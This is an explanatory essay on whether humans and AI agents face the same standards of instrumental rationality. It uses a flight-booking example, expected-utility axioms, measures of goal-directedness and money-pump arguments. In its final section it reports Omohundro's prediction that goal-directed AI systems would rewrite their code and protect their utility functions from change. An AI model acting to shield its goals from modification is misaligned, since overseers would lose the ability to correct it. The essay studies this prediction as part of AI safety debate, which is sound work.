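# Whether AI systems and humans should be held to the same standards of rationality in pursuing goals

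## What it means to judge how rationally an agent pursues a goal

Instrumental rationality is the choice of suitable means to one's goals, whatever those goals are. Philosophers, economists and psychologists developed the idea for people. It grew into a mathematical account of good choice, expected utility theory, under which an agent should pick the option whose outcomes are best on average, each weighted by its probability. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) borrowed this account and now describe many of their own systems as rational agents, though the term may not mean the same thing for AI systems as for people. *(Ir)rationality in AI* (Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi, 2023) surveyed how the field uses the term, found no single definition of a rational agent, and suggested that people and machines may need separate definitions.

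A traveller wants the cheapest flight from Washington to Cancún that leaves on Friday, includes one checked bag and lands before midnight. A user has told a software agent to find the same thing. The traveller and the agent each look at twenty of the two hundred fares on offer and stop, although a suitable fare further down the list is $50 cheaper. Both also reverse a preference when the website displays prices differently. They choose a one-stop flight at $310 over a nonstop at $340 when the website shows total prices, but they choose the nonstop when it lists the one-stop flight as $270 plus $40 for the bag. Have the traveller and the software made the same mistake?

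The reversal is invented for the example, but the rest is fairly ordinary. The Paypers' *Travelport, Mastercard complete live agentic flight booking* reports that an AI agent has searched for, booked, paid for and ticketed a real flight, with the customer approving the fare. AFAR's *The Right and Wrong Way to Use AI Agents* describes asking Google's Gemini agent for a nonstop flight from the Washington area to Cancún. The agent took 21 minutes to find a $767 fare. Google's conversational search then found one $138 cheaper in under ten seconds.

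### Goals, reasons and coherence

Judging the traveller or the software instrumentally means taking the goal as given. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) defines the notion as adopting suitable means to one's ends, so whether a trip to Cancún was worth wanting is a separate question. Philosophers disagree about whether reason can answer it. On a desire-based theory, an agent ought to do whatever would best satisfy its strongest intrinsic desires (the things it wants for their own sake), so reflecting on one's ultimate ends means finding out what one in fact desires. On a value-based theory, some ends are worth pursuing and others are not, whatever anybody happens to want. The entry considers a madman whose strongest desire is to start a nuclear war and who knows that pressing a button will do it. The desire-based theory implies that he ought to press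 the button, while the value-based theory presumably implies that he ought not to.

Both camps can still agree that pressing the button fits with everything else the madman wants and believes, because whether an action is coherent for an agent is a separate question from whether the agent has reason to do it. The answers can also differ when an agent is misinformed. Suppose a woman wants a gin and tonic and mixes one from a bottle that, unknown to her, holds petrol. Drinking it would cohere with her beliefs and desires, but if reasons depend on the actual facts, she has no reason to drink it. A traveller who buys a fare because the website wrongly lists the bag as free is in the same position, and so is software that relies on the same page.

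In the strict sense that the entry sets out, an agent is instrumentally incoherent when it intends an end, believes that it will reach the end only if it now intends some means, and does not intend the means. By this test, stopping a search early is often coherent. If the traveller intends to find a decent fare, she can stop even if she believes a cheaper one exists, because her goal doesn't require further searching. If she intends to get the cheapest fare and believes that she must read all two hundred to do so, stopping is incoherent. The verdict therefore depends on exactly what the goal is. The two agents differ here because the traveller can decide what she meant by "cheapest acceptable", while the software has to work from somebody else's words.

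A human traveller and a software agent also differ in how they can repair an incoherence. Philosophers such as John Broome hold that an agent who intends an end must intend the means it believes necessary, revise that belief, or give up the end. They give the requirement this wide scope to avoid a problem. If rationality required agents to intend the means to whatever they intend, then a ruler who intends to stay in power, and believes he can do so only by killing a rival, ought to intend the killing. Under the wide-scope requirement, a traveller looking for the cheapest fare is free to give up that goal. A software agent that gives up the goal its user set also becomes coherent again, but it fails at its job.

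Philosophers also disagree about how much coherence matters. Joseph Raz treats incoherence as a sign that an agent is not functioning well, which does not imply that the agent has a reason to be coherent on every occasion. This view applies easily to software, since any program can function well or badly. Critics reply that it does not explain why people who notice their own incoherence feel pressure to change their minds.

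Norms of rationality may not apply to software at all. In *Are language models rational?*, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) distinguish the irrational, which breaks norms that apply to it, from the arational, to which the norms do not apply. A person with contradictory beliefs is irrational, whereas a toaster is arational. The paper also separates a thin sense of "rational", in which a system is rational if it does what it is supposed to do, from a thicker one concerned with the internal states that produce the behaviour. The flight software can clearly be criticised in the thin sense, but whether the thicker sense applies depends on its internal states. Hofweber and colleagues conclude that norms of coherence apply to some language models (AI systems trained to predict text) and not to others. Their argument concerns beliefs, though, and they put off the question of intentions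 and desires, which matters most for the pursuit of goals.

### The axioms of expected utility

Decision theorists make coherence precise by stating conditions on preferences. A preference here is an agent's ranking of one option above another, or of the two as equal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) sets out the four conditions, or axioms, of the best-known version of the theory, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in 1944.

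Completeness requires that the agent can compare any two options. The traveller must rank a $310 fare that leaves at five in the morning above or below a $340 fare that leaves at noon, or call them equal. Many philosophers doubt that rationality requires this, because they think rationality governs the judgments people make and does not oblige them to have a judgment about everything. This objection does not arise if preferences are nothing more than choices. An agent that has to return a fare then satisfies completeness automatically, so the axiom is a rather uninformative test of software.

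Transitivity requires that if the traveller ranks the nonstop at least as high as the one-stop, and the one-stop at least as high as an overnight flight, she also ranks the nonstop at least as high as the overnight flight. The usual defence is the money pump, a series of trades that each look acceptable to an agent with circular preferences but together leave it poorer. Some philosophers object that rankings need not be transitive when different features stand out in different comparisons, such as price in one pair and comfort in the next.

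Continuity requires that small probabilities of any outcome, however good or bad, can be traded off against something else. Suppose that at equal prices the traveller ranks the nonstop first, the one-stop second and staying at home last. Then there must be a standby ticket, with some chance of the nonstop and otherwise no trip, that she finds exactly as good as a guaranteed seat on the one-stop. Many people accept a small risk of death for $10 when they cross the road to pick up a $10 bill, even though they say they would never accept such a risk for that amount.

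Independence requires the agent to ignore whatever two gambles have in common. If the traveller prefers the one-stop flight to the overnight flight, she must also prefer a coin toss between the one-stop and a $100 voucher to a coin toss between the overnight flight and the same voucher. The economist Maurice Allais constructed choices in which many people violate independence without seeming irrational, even though the requirement looks hard to deny in the abstract.

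Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if some utility function represents the agent as maximising expected utility:

expected utility of an option = sum over its outcomes of (probability × utility)

The utilities are derived from the traveller's preferences among gambles. Suppose staying at home has a utility of 0 and the nonstop has a utility of 1. If she is indifferent between the one-stop for sure and a standby ticket with a 75% chance of the nonstop and a 25% chance of staying at home, the one-stop has a utility of 0.75. She should then choose a standby ticket with an 80% chance over the one-stop, since its expected utility is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8. The scale is arbitrary. If the endpoints were 1 and 5, the one-stop would have a utility of 4. Nobody can therefore compare utilities across agents without further assumptions.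 Even if the software's rankings also yield 0.75 for the one-stop, the flight may not matter equally to both.

No utility function can rank the one-stop flight both above and below the nonstop. So if the two price displays describe the same pair of options, and nothing changed the agents' preferences between one display and the other, both agents have been incoherent. But passing this test would not show that either agent was good at finding cheap flights. An agent that ranks fares alphabetically by airline, and weighs its gambles accordingly, could satisfy every axiom. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on decision theory raises this puzzle in general form. The theory apparently requires both consistent preferences and a preference for the means to one's ends. The theorems seem to show that these are the same requirement, but there are many ways to be consistent, and perhaps not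 all of them amount to preferring the means to one's ends.

### Describing, evaluating and guiding

People use standards of rationality for different purposes. Bell, Raiffa and Tversky, in *Descriptive, Normative, and Prescriptive Interactions in Decision Making*, distinguish how people decide, how rational people should decide, and how to help people decide better. Baron (2012), in *The point of normative models in judgment and decision making*, assigns describing decisions to psychology, evaluating them to philosophy and improving them to engineering. With software, improving decisions usually means redesigning the program.

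It is easy to confuse describing how people choose with evaluating how well they choose. Many of economists' generalisations about how people choose are also claims about how people ought to choose. *Rationality, preferences and utility theory* points out that chemists, by contrast, make no claims about how molecules ought to behave. Baron warns that researchers who assume people are rational, and so base their standard on what people do, will conclude that people are rational and need no help.

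He gives a separate reason for not giving people the evaluative standard as a procedure to follow. Calculation takes time, which may be worth more than the improvement in the decision. Suppose the traveller values an hour of her evening at $30 and would need two hours to read the other 180 fares, while the software could read them in a minute at almost no cost. She would spend $60 worth of time to save $50. One evaluative standard, the lowest sum of ticket price and search cost, covers both agents, and by that standard she was right to stop and the software was not. The guidance that follows differs, because she should look at a few fares and buy, while the software should read the whole list. So the claim that the same standard applies to humans and AI can be true of evaluation but false of guidance. (Software that needs 21 minutes to find one fare might need the same guidance as the traveller.)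 Likewise, a single rule, such as taking the first acceptable fare under $320, might predict both agents' choices well without being a good rule for both.

José Luis Bermúdez has argued that no single version of decision theory can do all of these jobs. Buchak (2009), in a review of his *Decision Theory and Rationality*, finds that claim mostly convincing, and one of his arguments closely fits the bag fee example. To predict the reversal, a theory has to treat "$310" and "$270 plus $40" as different options, because the agents respond to them differently. To criticise the reversal, it has to treat them as the same option. Broome proposes counting two outcomes as different only if the difference could make it rational to prefer one of them. If the traveller's employer refunds air fares but not bag fees, for example, the split price gives her relevant information, and she has not reversed her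 preference. But applying this proposal requires already knowing which preferences are rational.

Bermúdez goes further and concludes that decision theory cannot serve any of its purposes, since a theory can assess agents only if it can also guide them. Buchak doubts this because critics also assess how the agent set up the problem, such as which options it left out, and the agent may be unable to deliberate about that. Her objection seems especially strong for software, where designers routinely assess features that the running program cannot reconsider. In The Business Times' *Last to board*, for example, a reporter asked Tara, an assistant made by the Indian travel company Ixigo, to plan a trip to a conference, and it offered flights a week too early. Ixigo's co-founder acknowledged that Tara should have found the dates and explained that the company had restricted it to certain sources.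 Tara failed to do what the reporter asked, but that does not show that it reasoned badly from the information it had, and in either case it was up to Ixigo to fix the problem.

### Three questions and four positions

The flight case raises three questions. The first is what makes a system's behaviour goal-directed. Einhorn and Hogarth observed that once one grants that behaviour has a goal, it is reasonable to call some ways of reaching it better than others because they are quicker or involve fewer errors. They thought it much less clear how to treat plants and animals, and definitions of goal-directedness also differ over software. The second question is whether the same norms apply to every agent that has goals. The third is practical, and concerns whether improving human decisions and improving machines are one research project or two.

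There are four main positions on norms. The simplest is that every agent with goals should meet the same requirements of consistency. Eliezer Yudkowsky defends this in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* by pointing to what happens to agents with circular preferences. A more flexible version keeps one principle but adjusts it to each agent's resources. An example is the computer scientist Stuart Russell's bounded optimality, which requires an agent to do as well as any program could on the same hardware in the same environment. A third position is that humans and AI systems are different kinds of agent and are subject to different norms, so a reversal that is a fault in the traveller might be no fault, or a different kind of fault, in the software. The fourth is that designers choose the standard for AI systems to suit a purpose, and they may not choose the strictest one available.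 Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi remark that designers seldom want an agent to be as rational as possible.

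## How goal-directedness is defined and measured

People say that guided missiles, laboratory rats, chess programs and travellers pursue goals, but they do not always mean the same thing. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, found no standard definition of an agent in AI research. They treat goal-directed behaviour as one of five dimensions on which a system can resemble an agent, and define it as the ability to form, understand and achieve objectives. By that definition, a traveller who searches all evening for a cheap flight and never finds one would score badly, even though she had a goal.

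Other definitions link having a goal less closely to reaching it, but they all keep some link, because behaviour organised towards an outcome must be at least somewhat suited to bringing it about. Any definition of goal-directedness therefore contains some standard of rationality, and these standards differ a good deal. This matters when comparing humans with AI systems, because if a definition counts only fairly rational systems as goal-directed, it follows from the definition that goal-directed systems are fairly rational.

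### Correction by feedback

*Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) contains an early definition of goal-directedness that covers machines. It is a founding paper of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. Rosenblueth and colleagues held that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to require negative feedback, in which signals from the goal hold back outputs that would otherwise overshoot it. They reasoned that a system needs some signals from its goal, at some time, to reach it. Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, traces the definition to Wiener and Bigelow's wartime attempt to build an anti-aircraft predictor, a device for forecasting where an enemy plane would be when a shell reached it. The project failed, but it led Wiener to think about purpose in terms of systems that use negative feedback to close the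 gap between their current state and a target.

A thermostat set to 20 degrees is a simple case of feedback. If it reads 17, it runs the heating until it reads 20. If somebody opens a window, it runs the heating for longer, so its behaviour persists through the disturbance until the room reaches 20 degrees. A machine aimed at a lamp in advance, with no signal from the lamp to steer it on the way, may hit the lamp just as reliably, but its behaviour involves no feedback.

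This is an undemanding standard of rationality. The system has to detect an error and reduce it, but it doesn't have to weigh several goals consistently or hold sensible probabilities. The standard also applies to humans and machines in the same way, as its inventors intended. Rosenblueth and Wiener later imagined a car chasing a man down a road, and asked what important difference it would make to an analysis of the car's behaviour whether a person or mechanical sensors and controls steered it.

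The definition has trouble with goals that do not exist. If the traveller is looking for a $100 nonstop flight to Cancún and no airline sells one, no signal can reach her from that fare. A defender of the definition can answer that the signal comes from comparing each fare she reads with a $100 target in her head. That seems right, and it also fits the thermostat, whose target is a setting on a dial. But it puts the goal inside the system, so it is no longer enough to watch how the system behaves towards things outside it.

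### Goals and habits

A rat may press a lever because it wants food and has learned that pressing produces it, or because the sight of the lever has come to trigger the press. Psychologists call the first behaviour goal-directed and the second habitual. The two can look identical while the rat is hungry, so experimenters tell them apart by making the food less valuable to the rat.

In an experiment published in 1981, Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson let rats earn one type of food pellet by pressing a lever and gave them another type for free. In a separate phase, they made some rats ill after eating the earned pellets and others ill after eating the free ones, so that each group came to avoid one food. They then let the rats press the lever again but delivered no food, so the rats could not learn during the test that pressing now produced something nasty. Rats that had come to avoid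 the earned pellets pressed less than rats that avoided the free ones. They must have combined what they knew about the lever with what they now felt about the food. Adams later found that rats with much more training kept pressing for food they no longer wanted.

This standard is close to what philosophers call means-end coherence. An action counts as goal-directed only if it depends on the outcome's present value and on a belief that the action leads to that outcome. The overtrained rat doesn't meet this standard, but psychologists don't usually call it irrational for that reason. They classify its lever pressing as a habit, which is inflexible but quick and takes little effort. This definition, like several of those below, therefore counts a failure of rationality as a lack of goal-directedness.

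The test applies to people, who rely on both kinds of control, and can be adapted to machines. Researchers often model the contrast with two types of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. One type stores a value for each action based on past rewards, while the other uses a model of its surroundings to predict the consequences of its actions. Suppose engineers reward a flight-booking program for buying fares with a checked bag, then change the reward so that bags add nothing to it. The first type would keep buying bags until further training corrected it, but the second could stop at once if it knew about the change.

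A language model that responds immediately when its user says "forget the bag" also seems to pass this test, though the change in value came from the user's words and not from anything that happened to the software. That difference matters on accounts that ground goals in an organism's maintenance of itself, such as Barandiaran and Rama's *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*. In any case, booking the right flight is weak evidence by the test's standard. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, cite Cecilia Heyes and Dickinson's argument that only strict laboratory conditions can test for intentions in animals, which implies that merely approaching food does not establish an intention.

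### The intentional stance

For the philosopher Daniel Dennett, a system has goals if an observer can predict its behavior well by treating it as a rational agent that will do whatever its beliefs and desires make sensible. He calls this the intentional stance and distinguishes it from two other ways to predict what a system will do. From the physical stance, the observer applies the laws of physics to the system's parts. From the design stance, the observer assumes that the system will work as designed, as people do with an alarm clock. Hardly anyone could predict a chess program's next move from its circuits, but an observer who assumes that it wants to win can be confident that it won't give away its queen for nothing.

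This procedure assumes that the system is rational. The observer works out what the system ought to believe and want, given its situation, and then what it ought to do. When the traveller reverses her choice between the $310 fare and the $340 fare, the observer can keep the assumption by supposing, for example, that she overlooked the bag fee on one of the displays or that her plans changed. If she makes a bad chess move, the observer usually concludes that she misread the position, not that she wanted to lose. The observer can explain some behaviour as slips, but if the slips become too frequent, the intentional stance no longer yields predictions and the observer has no more reason to attribute goals.

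On this account, humans and machines meet the same standard by definition, and even a thermostat qualifies in a small way. But anyone who uses the intentional stance to pick out the agents with goals, and then argues that all such agents should be rational, has already assumed a good part of the conclusion. It is also hard to see how anyone could use this method to show that a system has goals but pursues them in a thoroughly irrational way.

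A more common complaint is that the intentional stance is too easy to adopt. In the 1960s, users became attached to ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a therapist by picking out keywords and turning users' statements into questions. Dennett's defenders can reply that someone who knows ELIZA's rules predicts it better from the design stance, so the attachment was a mistake by Dennett's own test. This is a good reply, but it requires a way to compare the stances, and Dennett never gave an exact one. Laurent Orseau, Simon McGregor McGill and Shane Legg later computed how probable it is that an observed system is an "agent" or merely a "device". In their toy environments, running in circles was classified as device-like and heading straight for a particular zone as agent-like.

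### Goals as predictions

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turn Dennett's idea into a number. They ask how much better an observer could predict a system's choices by assuming that it is pursuing a given goal than by guessing at random. They call the result maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. With the symbols slightly simplified, it is

MEG(π, U) = max over m in M(U) of E[ Σ ( log m(D | Pa) − log(1/|dom(D)|) ) ]

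Here π is the agent's policy, which gives the probability that it chooses each option in each situation, and U is a utility function that the observer thinks it may be pursuing. D is a decision, Pa is the information the decision depends on, and |dom(D)| is the number of options. The sum runs over the decisions, and E averages over what the agent actually does. M(U) is a set of model agents that pursue U with varying success. For each achievable level of expected utility, the set contains the most random policy that reaches it. Using the most random policy avoids assuming anything about the agent beyond its level of success, and including every level allows an agent to have a goal without pursuing it perfectly.

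In their example, a mouse stands in the middle of a small grid, with cheese to its left or right with equal probability. The mouse can see where the cheese is. Its utility is +1 if it gets the cheese and −1 if it does not. It goes towards the cheese 80% of the time.

The model agents choose each direction with a probability proportional to exp(β × utility), where β is a "rationality parameter". At β = 0 the choice is random, and as β grows the model agent picks the better option more and more reliably. The best-fitting model should also go towards the cheese 80% of the time, which requires odds of four to one and therefore β = log 2, or about 0.69. Its average log-probability for the mouse's choices is

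0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 ≈ −0.50

A uniform guess gives each direction a probability of one half, so its average log probability is log 0.5 ≈ −0.69. The best model's average is about 0.19 nats higher (nats are the unit of information for natural logarithms). For a mouse that always finds the cheese, the best model predicts every move with certainty and scores log 1 = 0, so the difference is 0.69. The mouse that is right four times out of five therefore gets only about 28% of the maximum.

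A mouse that goes away from the cheese 80% of the time also scores 0.19, because a model with a negative β predicts its behavior equally well. MacDermott and colleagues defend this by saying that they are measuring how unlikely the mouse's performance is to be an accident, though they note that such cases could be given a negative sign instead. They also prove that rescaling the utilities doesn't change the score, which is necessary because utility scales are arbitrary. The maximum score depends on the size of the problem. It is 0.69 for one choice between two options but 2.30 for one choice among ten, so raw scores are of little use for comparing a person on one task with a program on another.

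The measure's standard of rationality is expected utility with noise, which allows agents to make mistakes as long as the mistakes are random and serious ones are less frequent. People's mistakes are often systematic, and the traveller's reversal tests how the measure handles them. Suppose she sees the two price displays equally often, and always picks the one-stop flight with the first and the nonstop with the second. If the observer defines utility over flights alone, no utility function predicts her choices better than chance, and she scores zero. If the observer defines it over combinations of flight and display, some utility function predicts her perfectly, and she scores 0.69. The formula doesn't determine which description to use. Software that shows the same reversal gets the same two scores, so the measure treats humans and machines alike, but only after somebody has decided which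 differences between outcomes count.

MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that a system's score depends on which variables its goal may concern. If the goal may concern the agent's own actions, then any agent that always acts the same way in the same situation gets the maximum score, since some utility function rewards doing exactly what it does. They therefore think it would be uninformative to measure how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it writes. An observer who doesn't think to measure the right variable could also give a strongly goal-directed system a low score.

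The measure was tested in a simulated grid of four rows and ten columns, where an agent had to reach a goal square without being blown over a cliff. As the agent's policy was made more random, its score fell towards zero, both for its assigned goal and for the best goal a small neural network could find to explain its behaviour. The task was then made easier by enlarging the goal area from one square to as many as four along each edge. The score for the assigned goal fell even though the agent was still behaving optimally, because doing well on an easy task is weaker evidence of trying. The score for the best-fitting goal stayed high because the agent went to the nearest squares in the goal area, and a narrower goal that rewarded only those squares explained its route better than the goal that had determined its policy.

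The measure has practical limits too. It requires running different policies in the environment, which is much easier with a simulation than with a person's life, and it may take too much computation in complex settings. Two almost identical policies can also receive very different scores if one early move sends them to different parts of the environment.

### Goals inside the system

A difficulty for all of these behavioural approaches is that an agent may fail because it lacks the ability rather than the goal. Tom Everitt and colleagues address this by comparing an agent's performance with the best it could do given its measured capabilities. Structural definitions instead look for the goal inside the system. *Goal-Directedness*, a short forum entry, describes agents that represent both the present state and a desired end state, compare them, and plan how to get from one to the other. *Towards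 a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness* is likewise about how an agent represents and uses its goal.

Definitions of goal-directedness differ in how much rationality they require. If a definition requires only a represented goal and some planning, a system that plans badly can still meet it. Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, gives a more demanding list: self-awareness, planning, choice by consequences, sensitivity to large-scale and long-term effects, flexibility, and coherence, by which he means that the system is unified behind the single plan it judges best. He treats each as a matter of degree. Still, under his list, internal conflict about what to do makes a system less goal-directed, and many people would rank below a modest program without such conflict.

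*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combines behavioural tests with a search for internal structure. The researchers gave GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small OpenAI language model, a text map of a grid with walls and asked it to move to a goal square one step at a time. They showed it the whole map because language models, including the most advanced ones they tried, did badly when they could see only part of a grid, which made it hard to tell whether a model lacked ability or lacked goal-directedness.

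The grids ranged from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 squares and from open floors to mazes. The model chose one of the best available moves 97.3% of the time on the smallest grids and 78.7% of the time on the largest. It always did so on open floors, and did so about two-thirds of the time in mazes. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no statistically significant difference, which suggests that the model was responding to the task and not to accidental features of the layout.

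Other grids contained a key. When a locked door blocked the way to the goal, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When the researchers removed the door, which made the key useless, the model still picked it up in 17% of its attempts, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards it. When two equally short paths led to the goal and a useless key lay on one of them, the model collected the key 67.3% of the time and reached the goal slightly less often than on the same grid without a key (71.4% against 75.5%). Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. This behaviour looks a little like that of the overtrained rat, which keeps working for something that has lost its value. The model could also be described as having a second, weak goal of collecting keys, and its behaviour alone isn't enough to choose between these descriptions.

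The researchers trained small classifiers, called probes, to reconstruct the map from the model's internal activity. The probes identified roughly 70% of the squares correctly. They usually placed the model and the goal within two steps of their true positions, but they captured the walls poorly. The researchers trained other probes to predict the model's upcoming moves. Using activity from after the model had written out its reasoning, these probes predicted the next move correctly 66.5% of the time, against 25% for guessing. Using activity from before the reasoning, they predicted all of the first five moves correctly 7.3% of the time, against about 0.1% for guessing. This suggests some planning beyond the next step, but not a detailed plan.

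The researchers then compared the model's moves with the best moves on the reconstructed map, which they treat as a record of the model's beliefs. On average, 82.5% of its moves were optimal on that map. Of the moves that were wrong on the real grid, an average of 57.9% were right on the reconstructed one. Arghal and colleagues take this to mean that many failures came from an imprecise picture of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness. This standard judges rationality relative to belief, so a woman who drinks petrol from a gin bottle, believing it is gin, also acts coherently.

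The inference has some weak points. The real grid generally explained the model's moves better than the reconstructed map did, which would be unexpected if the map accurately recorded the model's beliefs. Some wrong moves would also match the map by chance, since two of the four directions often lead towards a goal on open ground. The maps explained more of the moves when the researchers allowed for several possible positions of the model and the goal, but accepting more answers also made the test easier to pass. In preliminary attempts to alter the model's internal activity directly, the researchers changed its choices only when they altered every layer of the network at once. There is therefore fairly good evidence that the model contains information about its goal, but only weak evidence that this information drives its behaviour, as a structural definition requires.

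Probes of this kind have no straightforward equivalent for people, so even if a structural definition sets the same requirement for humans and machines, researchers have to check it in very different ways. Animals may also reach goals without representing them in the required form. Rajcic and Søgaard discuss a study by Mohamady El-Gaby and colleagues in which mice encoded how far they had progressed through a task, and conclude that a mouse need not represent a goal explicitly to reach it. If they are right, a strict structural definition would exclude some behaviour that almost everybody regards as goal-directed.

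### Whether any measure is objective

Rajcic and Søgaard think that no measure of goal-directedness can be objective. In their view, a score shows how well a modelling framework fits a system, not a property that the system has by itself.

Rajcic and Søgaard first remove the cheese from MacDermott and colleagues' example. Every route is now as good as every other, so a mouse that is looking for cheese behaves optimally even if it wanders at random. They say that the definition therefore makes any agent goal-directed towards anything outside its influence. The formula actually gives such an agent a score of zero. They concede this in a footnote but answer that zero is also the highest score any agent could get, so it does not show that the mouse lacks the goal. They are right about this, and MacDermott and colleagues also say that a lack of evidence need not mean a lack of goal-directedness.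 A score of zero is equally inconclusive for a mouse that will fall into a black hole whichever way it turns. The natural remedy is to put the cheese back and see what the mouse does, much as Adams and Dickinson changed the value of the food. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* also proposes tests based on intervention, to separate systems that only appear to have goals from those that store information about them. The missing cheese shows that one situation may be uninformative, but it does not show that no measurement is objective.

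A harder problem is how finely to describe the goal. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want that piece of cheese, any cheese, or just relief from hunger. Experimenters can separate some of these by swapping the cheese for another food or feeding the mouse beforehand. But each answer allows a finer question, and some pairs of goals will lead to the same behaviour in every test anyone can run. In MacDermott and colleagues' own experiment, for example, the best-fitting goal was narrower than the one that had determined the agent's policy. An observer who takes the intentional stance can easily accept this, since interpretations that predict equally well can be equally good. It is a bigger problem for anyone who wants to know what the system's goal really is. A researcher can at least ask a traveller whether she wanted the cheapest fare or merely a cheap one, although she may not have decided.

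Rajcic and Søgaard then add a second mouse. If one mouse sees the other move away from the smell of cheese, it has to judge whether its rival is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell, while its rival makes similar judgments about it. The causal diagram now contains loops, so the standard method of breaking a joint probability into separate steps no longer works. Game theory can handle this, but the computation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions, and the modeller has to assume in advance whether the mice are cooperating or competing. An observer could avoid the loops by treating one mouse's behaviour as a fixed part of the other's environment, but this would ignore any strategy between them. These difficulties seriously limit what can be measured in practice for AI systems that negotiate or compete with one another, and for people, who do so constantly. But a quantity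 can be very hard to compute and still not depend on who computes it, so the example supports the claim about objectivity less than the problem of fineness does.

They argue that looking inside the system does not remove the difficulty, because different systems may implement the same goal in different ways, and part of a goal may lie outside the agent, as when a mouse searches for something yellow that happens to be cheese. They also trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and found that a classifier could not identify from a network's weights which task it had learned. This test seems limited because the networks sorted points into classes, which required no planning, and the classifier used their raw weights. Arghal and colleagues instead examined a model's activity while it was doing a task and recovered the approximate location of its goal.

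The argument still shows that every score depends on a choice of variables and possible goals. The score is therefore relative but not a matter of opinion, just as two people who agree on a frame of reference will agree on an object's speed. Rajcic and Søgaard accept the measures as useful tools when researchers state their assumptions openly and apply the measures in suitable settings. They also recommend simulating many interacting agents to see how features such as persistence emerge. Researchers would still have to decide which features to look for. To compare a person with a machine, researchers need to describe the choices of both in the same terms. If they count the price display as relevant for the person but not for the software, they can produce almost any difference they like.

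### Where a definition should start

AI safety researchers have also disagreed, in a series of forum posts, about how to choose among definitions. One group first collected what earlier writers expected of a goal-directed system. It should pursue something narrower than an arbitrary utility function, and thinking of it as having a goal should help explain it. It should adapt when circumstances change, consider the long term, and become more efficient as it becomes more goal-directed. The group wanted to find a general concept that fits these expectations and then adapt it to AI.

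A critic replied that researchers should work backwards from the arguments that goal-directed AI would be dangerous. They should use whichever definition makes those arguments sound, and conclude that the arguments are wrong if no definition does. Defenders of the first approach doubted that anyone could show no such definition exists. They also thought an argument would already be doubtful if it failed under every definition close to ordinary usage.

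Another critic argued that researchers should start with an account on which humans want things, because the purpose of AI safety research is to build systems that do what humans want. The group answered that it did not mean to leave humans out, but that simpler systems would be easier to learn from. The critic also objected to defining goals by behaviour, because goals cause behaviour and a system could behave dangerously for other reasons. *Goal-Directedness and Behavior, Redux* argues in response that researchers care about the range of things a goal-directed system might do, and that even a purely structural definition has to limit that range.

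The two starting points are likely to produce different standards. A definition that starts from people has to allow for habits, changes of mind and inconsistent choices, or nobody would meet it. A definition that starts from dangerous AI tends to emphasise long-term planning, which psychologists and Dennett do not require. Someone who walks to the kitchen because she wants lunch is fully goal-directed by a psychologist's test, even if she has no plans for the afternoon, but she hardly meets a definition built around large-scale, long-term planning.

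## The case for one standard for every agent with goals

An agent can work against its own goals. For example, it can pay for something, pay again to undo the purchase, and end up with less of what it wants. People who think one standard covers every agent start from such failures. Whether an agent has failed depends only on what it wants and what it gets, so it doesn't matter whether it is made of neurons or computer chips.

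Decision theorists call such a plan a dominated strategy, meaning that another available plan is better in at least one respect the agent cares about and worse in none. They use the idea to defend the axioms of expected utility as requirements of rationality, and some AI researchers use it to predict how machines will behave. *There are no coherence theorems*, a 2023 post by the philosopher Elliott Thornley, traces the prediction to papers that the computer scientist Steve Omohundro wrote in 2007 and 2008. Omohundro argued that if expected utility can't represent a system's preferences, the system has "vulnerabilities", which make it lose resources for no benefit. An AI system with a goal has a motive to remove its vulnerabilities, and unlike a person, it might be able to rewrite its own code. He therefore expected AI systems to tend towards rationality, by turning their goals into utility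 functions and then protecting those functions from change.

Eliezer Yudkowsky predicts, a little more cautiously, that strong enough optimisation will remove any inconsistency that is easy to find, so people will be unable to name one in advance. He allows that engineers might use brute force to build a powerful system that nobody had optimised in this way. He is impressed that many theorems with different starting points seem to lead to probabilities and utilities, and that no rival theory has similar support.

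Whether an agent ought to be consistent is a separate question from whether it will become consistent. For example, a traveller may be at fault for an inconsistency she never fixes. But the same argument about losses is meant to answer both questions.

### The money pump

Suppose the traveller prefers the nonstop flight (A) to the one-stop (B) because it is quicker. She prefers the one-stop to the overnight flight (C) because she can sleep at home, and she prefers the overnight flight to the nonstop because she doesn't have to take a day off work. She would pay $1 to act on each preference.

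She starts with a ticket for A. A dealer offers her C in exchange for A and $1, and she accepts. She then gives him C and $1 for B, and B and $1 for A. She now has the ticket she started with and is $3 poorer. Software with the same three preferences and her credit card would make the same trades.

It is easy to see why no fixed set of values could produce these choices. If v stands for what a flight is worth to her in dollars, the three trades require

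v(C) ≥ v(A) + 1, v(B) ≥ v(C) + 1 and v(A) ≥ v(B) + 1.

Adding these inequalities together gives 0 ≥ 3, which is impossible, so an agent whose choices came from fixed dollar values would have to refuse at least one trade.

Beliefs can cause the same trouble. Suppose the traveller thinks there is a 60% chance that her flight will be late and a 60% chance that it won't. She should be willing to pay 60 cents each for two bets, one that pays $1 if the flight is late and one that pays $1 if it isn't. If she buys both, she spends $1.20 and gets back exactly $1. A set of bets that guarantees a loss is called a Dutch book, and Thornley accepts that an agent is vulnerable to one if and only if its degrees of belief break the rules of probability.

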